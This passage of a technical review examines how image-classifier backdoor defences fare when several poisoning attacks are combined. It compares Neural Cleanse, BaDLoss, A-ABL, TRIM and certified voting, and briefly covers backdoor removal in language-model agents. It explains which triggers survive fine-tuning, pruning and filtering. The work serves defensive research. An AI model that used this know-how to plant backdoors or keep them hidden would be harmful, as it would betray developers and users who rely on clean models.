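Either method could therefore remove one backdoor and leave another in the same model. Pruning enough neurons to stop several backdoors may also reduce accuracy more than the defender can accept. In a GTSRB model with one backdoor, Wang and colleagues found that 1% of the neurons in one layer were enough for the backdoor to work, but they had to remove almost 30% of the layer's neurons to stop it, because others could take over. If several backdoors use different neurons, stopping them all may require removing even more.

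Li and colleagues tested removal methods on CIFAR-10 models with ten triggers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of five triggers before and after fine-tuning on 500 clean images.

| Trigger | Same target for all ten | Next class in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 100% → 28.1% | 81.0% → 75.3% |
| Adv (altered checkerboard) | 100% → 19.2% | 81.0% → 75.5% |
| Blended pattern | 99.6% → 99.1% | 77.2% → 25.1% |
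| Stripes | 99.3% → 98.9% | 88.0% → 51.3% |
| Dynamic | 97.4% → 97.6% | 89.7% → 81.1% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the checkerboard backdoor and left the blended pattern intact when the attacks shared a target, but did the opposite with next-class targets. The triggers were the same both times, so their size or visibility alone cannot explain the reversal.

How well pruning worked also depended on the backdoors' targets. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons that most easily cause errors when disturbed, reduced the average ASR to 9.7% with a shared target, but only to 67.5% with next-class targets and 79.1% with random ones. Every case had ten backdoors, so their number does not explain the difference.

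Li and colleagues suggest that having several triggers prevents the model from forgetting its backdoors during fine-tuning, and that the triggers activate the network in inconsistent ways, which makes pruning less effective. Both ideas are conjectures, because these tests include no single-trigger models for comparison.

Single backdoors also differ in how well they survive fine-tuning on clean images. Wang and colleagues tested this on six models, each with one backdoor. In the four models backdoored through poisoned data, the ASR stayed above 93%. In the other two, the attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons and then retrained the model to respond to it, and the ASR fell to 10.9% and 0%. Wang and colleagues think that this kind of backdoor depends on a few finely adjusted neurons, which even clean training easily disturbs. The result from Li and colleagues fits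 this idea, because they planted a trigger of the same optimised type through poisoned data, with a shared target, and its ASR was still 92.9% after fine-tuning.

Pruning can also appear to succeed when it has not. In one of the two models with finely adjusted neurons, Wang and colleagues chose which neurons to remove by using the trigger their search had recovered. After they removed 30%, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

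## How much does single-attack testing understate the risk?

For some defences, testing one attack at a time greatly understates the risk. When Alex and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on GTSRB against single attacks, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 9.72%. With all six attacks in the training set, it was 89.24%, the same as with no defence. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures cut the ASR of the dimple pattern to 1.87% when it was the only attack. With six other attacks present, its ASR was 99.80%.

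Other defences did better against several attacks than against one, especially on Imagenette. Across the eight defences, the mean ASR with several attacks instead of one rose from 47% to 63% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 75% on GTSRB, but fell from 56% to 42% on Imagenette. Single-attack tests are a poor guide to how a defence will cope with several attacks, and can either understate or overstate the risk.

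### Eight defences on three datasets

Each cell below gives two percentages. The first is the mean ASR over separate runs with one attack each, and the second is the mean ASR over all the attacks in a single run.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20 → 81.12 | 74.41 → 89.24 | 74.04 → 72.81 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.58 → 81.12 | 9.72 → 89.24 | 65.87 → 50.57 |
| Activation Clustering | 66.25 → 83.23 | 59.50 → 88.84 | 46.92 → 52.10 |
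| Spectral Signatures | 21.69 → 46.36 | 50.87 → 80.79 | 44.01 → 30.62 |
| Frequency Analysis | 9.90 → 75.33 | 61.15 → 73.91 | 74.04 → 72.81 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.34 → 63.87 | 45.45 → 86.20 | 70.97 → 32.77 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 50.54 → 67.15 | 69.74 → 81.73 | 57.90 → 24.68 |
| Causal Backdoor Defense | 9.68 → 15.06 | 12.24 → 9.66 | 16.80 → 25.50 |
| Poisoned Sample Sensitivity | 81.99 → 75.42 | 75.62 → 88.24 | 71.46 → 44.86 |

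The mean rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons and fell in nine. The ranking of the defences also changed. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse went from best of the eight to worst, and on Imagenette, Cognitive Distillation went from fourth to first.

Some of these changes have little to do with how well the defence works. Frequency Analysis had the largest rise on CIFAR-10, from a low 9.90% in the single-attack runs. Clean accuracy in those runs was only 33%, against 91% in the multi-attack run, so the models had barely learned to classify ordinary images, let alone respond to triggers.

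That multi-attack result changed between versions of the study. In a 2024 preprint, Alex and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 9.84% for this run, which is no better than guessing, and a mean ASR of 28.52%. Their other multi-attack results for existing defences on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are the same in both versions.

Causal Backdoor Defense has low figures throughout for a similar reason. Its average clean accuracy ranged from 37% to 72%, depending on the dataset and the number of attacks, so few developers would accept the resulting model.

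On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack distorts the comparison. It failed when used alone, even without a defence, but worked well alongside the other attacks. Its failure alone lowers every single-attack mean in that column except Causal Backdoor Defense's. Excluding it turns three of the seven rises into small falls: Frequency Analysis goes from 73% to 70%, Cognitive Distillation from 84% to 79% and Poisoned Sample Sensitivity from 89% to 88%. The large rises remain, with Neural Cleanse going from 11% to 88% and Anti-Backdoor Learning from 54% to 85%. The pixel attack still shows how single-attack testing can understate risk, because anyone who tested it alone would have dismissed it as harmless.

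### Counting the reversals

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, so the table counts how often the outcome for an individual attack switched between the two settings. A defence counts as stopping an attack if the ASR is below 10% and as failing if it is above 50%. The table leaves out Causal Backdoor Defense, Frequency Analysis on CIFAR-10 and the single-pixel attack on GTSRB, for the reasons above.

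| Dataset | Comparisons | Stopped alone, failed with several | Failed alone, stopped with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| GTSRB | 35 | 9 | 1 |
| Imagenette | 35 | 0 | 5 |

Neural Cleanse accounts for six of the 15 reversals in the third column. Another four involve the checkerboard attack on GTSRB. When tested alone, this attack had an ASR below 2% after five of the seven defences, including Neural Cleanse. With the other attacks present, its ASR was between 91% and 95% after all seven.

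The checkerboard's five reversals may share a cause, which would make them weaker evidence than five unrelated reversals. For Frequency Analysis, which judges each image separately, the classifier may simply have differed between the two runs. Or some checkerboard images may always get through the filter, too few to matter on their own but enough when thousands of images with a single altered pixel in the corner reinforce them.

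The reversals in the last column are just as large. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus attack's success rate under Anti-Backdoor Learning was 81.59% when the attack was alone and 4.99% when it was one of seven. Under Cognitive Distillation, the rate fell from 83.99% to 0.00%. On Imagenette, both defences failed against the dimple pattern and the frequency attack when each was alone, but stopped them when all five attacks were present.

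Five of these eight favourable reversals involve an attack that became much stronger when combined with the others. Without a defence, the ASR of Narcissus on CIFAR-10 rose from 76% alone to almost 100% in combination, and the ASR of the frequency attack on Imagenette rose from 52% to 91%. A backdoor that the model learns more thoroughly may give its training images a more distinctive loss or a smaller mask, making them easier to find. This is only a guess, and the single-pixel attack on GTSRB is a counterexample. It gained even more from the other attacks, yet every defence with usable clean accuracy missed it.

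On Imagenette, the best defence, Cognitive Distillation, cut the attack success rate of the random-noise attack from 71.16% to 26.31%, but cut those of the checkerboard and stripes attacks by only six or seven percentage points. Alex and colleagues write that all three attacks completely bypassed it, which doesn't match their figures for the random-noise attack.

### Single-attack tests already showed many failures

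In the single-attack runs on each dataset, every defence that kept usable clean accuracy left at least one attack with an ASR above 56%. Spectral Signatures had the lowest mean ASR of these defences on CIFAR-10, but the checkerboard attack still had an ASR of 88.62% against it. Someone who ran all the single-attack tests and judged each defence by its worst result would have rejected all of these defences without combining any attacks.

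Published tests therefore miss part of the risk because they try too few kinds of attack. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tried between one and five attacks. The most common were the patch from *BadNets* and a blended pattern, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Testing more kinds of attack, still one at a time, would expose many weaknesses.

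Single-attack testing would not expose all of a defence's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures passed a single-attack test against the dimple pattern, a common type of trigger, and the problem appeared only when that attack was combined with others.

A defence that fails against single attacks also has little room to get worse. On CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Poisoned Sample Sensitivity had a slightly higher mean ASR in the single-attack runs than no defence. Their means were lower in the multi-attack run, but this does not show that they cope well with several attacks, because both still left at least four of the seven backdoors with an ASR above 60%.

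### Ten triggers and five removal methods

Li and colleagues also tested their four detection methods on CIFAR-10 models whose ten triggers had different targets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method gives a backdoored model a more suspicious score than a clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Compared with ten triggers that shared a target, AUROC was nearly 50% lower when the target was the next class and about 40% lower when the targets were random.

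When all the triggers lead to one label, the model still has a single abnormal class, much as it would with one attack. A single-attack test is therefore easy for a defence both because there is only one trigger and because there is only one target label, and adding more triggers with the same target changes only the number of triggers.

The researchers then tried five methods for removing the backdoors, with 500 clean images as the defender's data. The table shows the mean ASR that remained, in percent. (These means come from the figures for the individual triggers, because a few of the printed averages are off by up to about two points.)

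| Method | Same target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 82 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning | 79 | 68 | 86 |
| Fine-pruning | 65 | 64 | 80 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 31 | 54 | 63 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 10 | 68 | 79 |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 26 | 49 | 66 |

Adversarial neuron pruning with a shared target is the clear exception, with a mean attack success rate of 9.74%. It removed the single-pixel backdoor completely and left six others below 12%. But the striped trigger still worked on 42.86% of images, and clean accuracy fell from 93.98% to 85.30%. With random targets, the same method almost eliminated the warping trigger (3.04%) but left each of the other nine above 65%.

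Li and colleagues did not run the same defences on models with one trigger, so their results don't show how much single-attack testing understates the risk. Fine-tuning might have left a mean ASR of 79% even if each model had contained only one trigger. Figures from the papers that introduced the defences can't provide that comparison, because they come from tests with other triggers, networks and settings.

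### Comparisons outside these two studies

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* directly compares removing single and multiple backdoors from language-model agents. The defender, who does not know the attacker's trigger, fine-tunes their own backdoor into the model in the hope of overwriting the attacker's. This erased about 56% of backdoors that were alone in the model, but only 28 of 78 (36%) when two to four had been trained in together.

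The difference in danger is probably smaller than those 20 points suggest. Most of the additional surviving backdoors no longer worked as before. Some were only partly intact, and in others the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's chosen action instead of the attacker's. The 78 cases are also not independent trials, because the researchers tested several defensive backdoors on each of a small number of jointly poisoned models.

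A more recent image defence, presented in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), worked almost as well against two triggers as against one. It looks for suspicious regions in an input and neutralises them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR from 97.17% to 3.30% with one trigger and from 91.56% to 3.45% with two. The paper warns against generalising from this result, because the method checks whether altering a region changes the model's prediction. If two triggers in an image both produce the target label, altering the weaker one may not change the prediction, and the method may overlook it. The test also used only two triggers, far fewer than seven or ten.

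### What else differed between the tests

In Alex and colleagues' tests, adding attacks also added poison, because each attack kept its full budget. On CIFAR-10, a typical single-attack run had 1% poison and the multi-attack run had about 8%. More poison can defeat a defence even when it all comes from one attack. Abad, Krček and colleagues tested defences against one attack at a time on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. After Spectral Signatures was applied, the average ASR was 63.5% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. Some of this rise is due to attacks that work better with more poison even without a defence. With Neural Attention Distillation, however, ASR fell from 33.2% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 20.5% at 5%.

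The rises in the multi-attack runs therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the variety of attacks, because the total amount of poison also increased. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare seven attacks at about 1% each with one attack at 8%. A developer who faces independent attackers still has to deal with the extra poison, however, because each attacker adds more.

Single-attack tests are also easier because they contain less poison, which leaves more room for error in the fixed removal quotas of Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation. But the quota cannot be the main influence everywhere, because the multi-attack run on Imagenette had about as much poison as the one on CIFAR-10, and both defences did much better in the Imagenette run than against single attacks.

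The size of a change in ASR can also mislead, because a backdoor often needs only a small part of its poisoned images to work. In Li and colleagues' parallel tests with a shared target, a blended pattern had a mean ASR of 95.59% with 50 images and 52.38% with ten. A filter that removes 450 of an attacker's 500 images may therefore achieve almost nothing, while one that removes 499 succeeds. The jump from 1.87% to 99.80% for Spectral Signatures might reflect a fairly small drop in the share of poison it removed. The developer still ends up with a working backdoor, but the cause may be easier to fix than it appears from the figures.

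Alex and colleagues also changed several of the defences. They turned Neural Cleanse into a filtering defence that removes training images which strongly activate the same neurons as the recovered trigger. They gave Frequency Analysis only 250 clean images to build its classifier. They tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings on GTSRB and Imagenette. The comparison between one attack and several is still fair, because each defence had the same form in both cases. The absolute figures are weaker evidence about the original methods, which might do better or worse.

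The choice of target labels adds another uncertainty. The published paper says the researchers drew each target at random and allowed repeats. The preprint says all the attacks had different targets, and specifically that the checkerboard and single-pixel attacks did. Most of the figures are identical, so the two descriptions presumably refer to the same models, and they cannot both be right in general.

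If the preprint is correct, no class contained more than one attack. That would rule out two attacks sharing a class as the reason Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures failed. It would also rule out a shared target with the checkerboard as the reason the single pixel succeeded on GTSRB. Alex and colleagues suggest in the preprint that training on the checkerboard instead made the network attend to that corner. On CIFAR-10, seven different targets would mean that seven of the ten classes had a backdoor, which would almost certainly distort the median that Neural Cleanse uses.

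Whichever description is right, each multi-attack figure comes from one assignment of targets. Given how much the target arrangement mattered in Li and colleagues' tests, another assignment could have produced noticeably different results.

Finally, the tables report one run per condition, with no margin of error. Abad, Krček and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using a patch trigger and a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them. Moderate differences in the first table, such as Activation Clustering's rise from 47% to 52% on Imagenette, could easily be chance. Even a large reversal for a single attack may not recur. The failure of Neural Cleanse is better supported. On both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it removed at least two backdoors when each was the only one present,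 but none when all were present together.

### What an average hides

More attacks increase the risk even if they do not affect one another at all. Suppose a defence stops any given attack with a probability of 90%, and its successes are independent. The probability that it stops all seven is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48.$$

On average, the defence stops 6.3 of the seven attacks. If the stopped attacks never work and the others always do, the expected mean ASR is only 10%, yet more than half the time at least one trigger gives an attacker full control. With ten attacks, the probability of stopping them all falls to 35%.

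The assumption of independence is probably false. If the same weakness lets every attack through, the defence stops all seven up to 90% of the time, but if its failures never coincide, the figure can be as low as $1 - 7 \times 0.1$, or 30%. The multi-attack results suggest that some failures may occur together, as with the checkerboard and the single pixel on GTSRB, but one run per condition is too little to estimate how strongly they are linked.

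The measured averages have the same problem. On Imagenette, Causal Backdoor Defense left a mean ASR of 25.50% when all five attacks were present. Four of the attacks had ASRs below 12%, but the stripes worked on 98.33% of images. An attacker who used all five methods would need only that one. If the attacks came from five different people, four would have failed, but the fifth could still control the developer's model.

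A developer who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use is in a better position. If a method has a 90% chance of finding each of seven backdoors, again independently, it will almost certainly find at least one. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) found such an effect in CIFAR-10 models. It scores detection with Youden's J, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Models with one backdoor gave scores of 0.79 to 0.86, depending on the variant of the method. When all ten classes had a backdoor, four of the five variants scored 1.00.

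Whether several attacks make a poisoned model easier to detect depends on what the detection method compares. Neural Cleanse, for instance, compares each class with the others, so it has no clean majority to use as a reference when most classes have a backdoor. Even reliable detection helps only a developer who can discard the model. A developer who has to repair it must find every backdoor, and each additional attack makes that less likely.

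## Which defences hold up when several attacks are present?

In the multi-attack tests by Alex and colleagues, only their own defence, BaDLoss, stopped most backdoors without ruining the model. It cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) to between 8% and 19% on four datasets. But it discarded 40% of the training data, and on every dataset at least one backdoor still worked on a third or more of the images.

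Other methods can detect a model with several backdoors or clean the images it receives, but researchers have tested them on only two or three attacks at a time. Methods based on voting have a mathematical guarantee against any number of attackers, but on CIFAR-10 that guarantee typically covers fewer than ten poisoned images.

### BaDLoss

Unlike Anti-Backdoor Learning, which checks for low loss at one moment, BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics) looks for images whose loss follows an unusual course over many passes through the data. It works as follows:

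1. The defender includes 250 trusted images in the training set and trains a model for 30% of the usual number of passes. That is 30 passes on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 75 on Imagenette and 15 on ImageNet-1k.
2. After each pass, the defender records the loss of every training image. The list of losses for one image is its trajectory.
3. For each image, the defender finds the 50 trusted images with the most similar trajectories and calculates a score from the distances to them.
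4. The defender removes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

If $s_i$ is the trajectory of image $i$ and $N_{50}(i)$ holds the 50 nearest trusted trajectories, the score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{g \in N_{50}(i)} \ln\big(\lVert s_i - g \rVert_2 + 10^{-8}\big).$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and the tiny constant prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Only the ranking of the scores matters.

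In an invented example with three passes, two trusted images have losses of (2.0, 1.2, 0.6) and (1.8, 1.0, 0.6), and the score uses both.

| Image | Loss after each pass | Distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.9, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.14, 0.24 | −3.36 |
| Poisoned, learned quickly | 1.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.54, 1.28 | 0.68 |
| Poisoned, learned slowly | 2.6, 2.4, 2.0 | 1.94, 2.14 | 1.42 |
| Poisoned, slow at first, then quick | 2.6, 1.1, 0.0 | 0.85, 1.00 | −0.15 |

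All three poisoned images score well above the clean one. The third behaves like the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10. After the second pass its loss is 1.1, equal to the average loss of the trusted images, so a defence that checked only at that point would miss it.

Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on the same attacks as the eight older defences. All figures are percentages.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | ImageNet-1k |
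|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR, no defence | 81.12 | 89.24 | 72.81 | 88.57 |
| Mean ASR, BaDLoss | 7.98 | 10.29 | 19.17 | 15.61 |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 91.76 | 97.09 | 90.85 | 57.99 |
| Clean accuracy, BaDLoss | 88.43 | 94.75 | 85.58 | 54.49 |
| Most successful remaining attack | Stripes, 33.52 | Frequency, 49.32 | Stripes, 53.18 | Stripes, 46.00 |

Causal Backdoor Defense did slightly better than BaDLoss on GTSRB, with a mean ASR of 9.66%, but its model lost 25 points of clean accuracy. On Imagenette, Cognitive Distillation came fairly close to BaDLoss, with a mean ASR of 24.68% and clean accuracy 2.5 points higher.

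The stripes were the hardest attack to defend against on three of the four datasets, and on Imagenette BaDLoss hardly weakened them. This may be because they are a clean-label attack, which could lead the model to learn the striped images much as it learns ordinary ones, although BaDLoss cut the ASR of Narcissus, another clean-label attack, to 7.81%. Or the stripes, which the researchers make twice as strong for testing, may mislead even a model without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, their ASR was still 18.59% after the researchers had removed 70% of the training data. Testing the stripes on an unpoisoned model would show whether they work without a backdoor.

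### How much of this comes from removing more data?

The older filters with a fixed quota removed 15% of the data in these tests, while BaDLoss removed 40%. A larger quota makes it easier to catch all the poison. The next table gives BaDLoss's clean accuracy and mean ASR, in that order, at other quotas.

| Share removed | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.33 / 82.24 | 96.84 / 48.16 |
| 20% | 90.95 / 60.24 | 97.59 / 35.94 |
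| 30% | 89.88 / 33.25 | 96.06 / 24.47 |
| 40% | 88.43 / 11.35 | 94.75 / 10.53 |
| 50% | 85.75 / 6.39 | 91.45 / 4.96 |
| 60% | 81.69 / 7.25 | 89.49 / 0.91 |

On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 60% after removing a fifth of the data, while Spectral Signatures left only 46% after removing 15%. BaDLoss's advantage on this dataset therefore depends on its larger quota, and Spectral Signatures might have done as well with the same one. On GTSRB, BaDLoss's ranking itself was better. It achieved a lower mean ASR by removing 10% of the data than any of the three older fixed-quota filters did by removing 15%, all of which left a mean ASR above 80%.

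The mean ASRs at 40% differ from those in the first table, although the settings are the same. On CIFAR-10, the mean is 7.98% in one place and 11.35% in another. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random-noise attack, whose ASR is 6.16% with the lower mean and 29.69% with the higher one. Clean accuracy and five of the other six ASRs match to two decimal places, so the researchers probably measured the same model twice.

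The noise attack's success also varied with the network. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 test with different networks, its attack success rate after the defence was 3.26% on ResNet-18 and 77.53% on ResNet-34, so a developer using ResNet-34 would still have had a model with a working backdoor.

Alex and colleagues chose the 40% quota after seeing how well the CIFAR-10 attacks worked at each setting, so the CIFAR-10 result somewhat overstates how well the defence works. They then applied the same quota to the other datasets. A real defender can't choose a quota this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the triggers. The researchers suggest that defenders instead decide how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose and remove as much data as that allows.

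### What BaDLoss costs

On GTSRB, BaDLoss removed 95.1% of the poisoned images. Only about 10% of the data was poisoned, so the other images it was set to remove must have been clean, and it removed about a third of all clean images.

BaDLoss rejected 25.5% of the clean images in the most common tenth of classes, which have about 1,300 images each, and 52.5% in the rarest tenth, which have about 140 each. A model trains on few examples of a rare class, so its loss on them is more erratic and looks more suspicious. Alex and colleagues suggest choosing trusted images from every class to reduce the problem, but they did not test this. They think erratic losses may also explain why BaDLoss did worst on Imagenette, their smallest dataset.

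When several attacks are present, the average loss can jump, which adds noise, so BaDLoss ignores any pass in which the average loss is more than twice the average of the last three accepted passes. According to the researchers, the jumps still harm its performance, but the number of attacks had no consistent effect on mean ASR. With BaDLoss, mean ASR was higher with several attacks than with one on CIFAR-10 (7.98% against 4.02%) and Imagenette (19.17% against 13.05%), but much lower on GTSRB (10.29% against 32.70%).

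The computing requirements are moderate. The first training run adds about 30% to the computation needed to train the final model, and the recorded losses for ImageNet-1k take up only 72 megabytes. The researchers estimate that the Neural Cleanse search takes as much computation as 200 passes through the data on a ten-class dataset and 860 on GTSRB.

An attacker who knew about BaDLoss might try to make poisoned images behave like clean ones during training. Alex and colleagues expect this to take a lot of resources, but they did not test it. All the attacks in their experiments predate BaDLoss, so the results give little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who is trying to evade it.

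### Chaining two defences

BaDLoss applies one measure to every attack. A defender could also combine two methods that catch different attacks. A-ABL, a defence from Zhao and Wressnegger's *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2024), does this.

One defence first trains a model on all the data, then makes tiny changes to each training image, designed to make the model misclassify it. This usually works on ordinary images but fails on those with a conspicuous trigger patch, because the model relies so heavily on the patch that small changes elsewhere don't alter its prediction. The defence removes the images whose predictions stay the same.

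Faint triggers that cover the whole image survive this filter, so the researchers retrain the model on images altered to mislead it as much as possible, a method called adversarial training. The alterations disrupt faint triggers, so the model doesn't learn them.

The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent, with each stage alone and with both.

| Attack | Filter only | Adversarial training only | Both |
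|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.53 | 100.00 | 1.26 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 99.93 | 99.83 | 6.88 |
| Blended picture | 99.95 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| Warping | 98.60 | 3.61 | 3.31 |

In the second row, neither stage stopped the attack on its own. The filter reduced the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 0.32%. A model trained normally on the filtered data still learned the backdoor, but an adversarially trained model did not.

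Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, A-ABL had a mean attack success rate of 3.00% and a clean accuracy of 82.90%. Adversarial training accounts for most of the lost accuracy. On unpoisoned data, A-ABL reached 83.77%, while Causal Backdoor Defense, which doesn't use adversarial training, reached 93.02%. Adversarial training also makes the A-ABL model harder to fool with small changes to its inputs.

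This design looks good for mixed attacks, but Zhao and Wressnegger tested each attack separately. Several attacks together would bring more poison as well as more variety. When they doubled the poisoning rate of a single attack to 20%, the defence still kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 8% for five of six attacks. Against the sixth, the warping attack, ASR rose to 14.28% and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%.

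### Judging each class alone

Neural Cleanse can check a trained model for backdoors without its training data, but only by comparing the model's classes. Xiang and colleagues use a measure they call expected transferability, which doesn't require this comparison.

To check whether a backdoor targets the class "airplane", the defender takes a few clean images from the other classes and searches for the smallest change to each that makes the model classify it as "airplane". The defender then applies each change to the other images and counts how many of them also switch. Expected transferability is the average share that switch. If there is no backdoor, the smallest change usually depends on some detail of one image and seldom works on another. If there is one, the search tends to find something close to the trigger, which works on almost any image.

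The method flags a class if the share is above one half. To see where this threshold comes from, take two random images. Let $p_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $p_{\text{none}}$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, the change works in only one direction, and each direction is equally likely. Expected transferability is therefore

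$$p_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{none}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{none}}).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $p_{\text{both}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{none}}$. For a clean class with $p_{\text{both}} = 5\%$ and $p_{\text{none}} = 80\%$, it is 0.125. For an attacked class with $p_{\text{both}} = 90\%$ and $p_{\text{none}} = 2\%$, it is 0.94. No other class appears in the formula, so the threshold stays the same however many classes have backdoors.

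The claim that clean classes always stay below one half rests on an observation, not a mathematical proof. A change that makes a classifier mislabel two images at once usually has to be larger than a change that makes it mislabel only one. Xiang and colleagues checked this on clean classifiers for six datasets and found that it held for most pairs of images.

They then trained classifiers on three datasets with one, two and three attacks. The table gives the highest expected transferability of any class in each classifier.

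| | No attack | One attack | Two attacks | Three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| STL-10 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Every attacked classifier was above the threshold and every clean one below it, although the defender had at most three images per class. But each cell represents a single classifier, and the highest value shows only that the method found at least one attacked class.

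A further experiment compared expected transferability with an earlier detector by the same group, which looks for an outlier among the classes. The researchers made ten small classification tasks, each with five classes from CIFAR-10. Expected transferability detected all ten models with one attack and all ten with two, and it raised no false alarms on ten clean models. The earlier detector also detected all ten models with one attack but none with two, so testing with one attack alone would not have shown this difference in detection.

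The best evidence that the method can find every attacked class comes from two-class classifiers. It flagged both classes in 163 of the 170 classifiers where both had a backdoor. The method needs a suitable search for each kind of trigger. The search for small changes spread over the image raised no false alarms on 145 clean classifiers, while the search for patches raised 14. In most of the missed attacks, the search seems to have failed to recover the trigger, so the method depends on how well that search works.

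Expected transferability identifies the attacked classes but does not remove the backdoors, so Alex and colleagues left it out of their comparison. It also doesn't count the backdoors, because it flags only one class when two triggers share a target label.

### Cleaning each input

A defence can also leave the backdoors in the model and remove triggers from incoming images. TRIM, presented in *Beyond Small Patches*, does this without training data or access to the model's weights. It divides each image into regions and skips those that cover more than a quarter of the picture, since they probably show the main object or the background. It then paints over each remaining region in turn and reruns the classifier. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it paints over all the suspicious regions together and classifies the result.

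In TRIM's own test with two triggers on CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was 3.45% with TRIM and 11.50%, 19.80% and 38.50% with three other defences. TRIM also lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.73% to 84.13%.

If an image contains two triggers that each work alone, each would keep TRIM from detecting the other. This evidently rarely happened in the test, perhaps because one trigger was stronger or because the model had learned to rely on the two together. TRIM also stores the triggers it finds, so after finding the stronger trigger in one image, it can detect it in the next and search for the weaker one.

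Independent attackers would seldom put their triggers on the same image, which should make TRIM's task easier. TRIM examines one image at a time, so backdoors whose triggers are absent from that image should matter little. The test did not cover models with many backdoors when each image contains only one trigger.

Triggers that cover the whole image could be harder for TRIM to handle, because it ignores large regions and its main tests used 3×3-pixel triggers. Triggers that vary from image to image were also a problem, and their attack success rate (ASR) was 16.34% after the defence. For large images, TRIM fills in the regions with an image generator, which takes about six seconds per region.

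### Guarantees that cover all attackers together

The defences so far have worked against particular attacks, and a new attack could defeat them. Certified defences instead guarantee that a prediction won't change as long as the total amount of poison is below some limit.

The standard method is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based on the image itself, such as the sum of its pixel values. An image added by an attacker therefore ends up in only one part and can change at most one vote.

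Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of images added or removed is at most

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

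Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an image, with 32 votes for "frog", 12 for "airplane" and 6 for "deer". Airplane wins ties with frog because it comes first in the list, so the limit is $(32 - 13)/2 = 9.5$, rounded down to 9 added images. Nine images could move at most nine votes from frog to airplane, and frog would still win by 23 to 21. A tenth could produce a tie.

All attackers share this allowance. If three attackers add three images each, the total is nine and the guarantee holds, whatever triggers they use. A fourth attacker adding three more brings the total to twelve, and the guarantee no longer applies, although each attacker alone is far below the limit. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only four altered images.

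The limit assumes that all the poison pushes towards the same wrong answer. If the twelve images came from attackers with different aims, six might move votes to airplane and six to deer. Frog would then have 20 votes, airplane 18 and deer 12, so the prediction would still be frog. Independent attackers may therefore do less damage than one attacker using the same amount of poison.

For a backdoor, the relevant guarantee is that the poison has not changed the vote on the image with the trigger. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this is useful only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

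Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the method can withstand while still guaranteeing a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Changes withstood | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |

Using more classifiers raises the highest possible limit, which is half their number. But each classifier then has less data to learn from, so they make more mistakes and agree less often. Even the best limit achieved on CIFAR-10 is too low to cover the attacks in this report. The smallest of the seven that Alex and colleagues used, Narcissus, alters 25 images, which counts as 50 changes. All seven together amount to about 8,000 changes.

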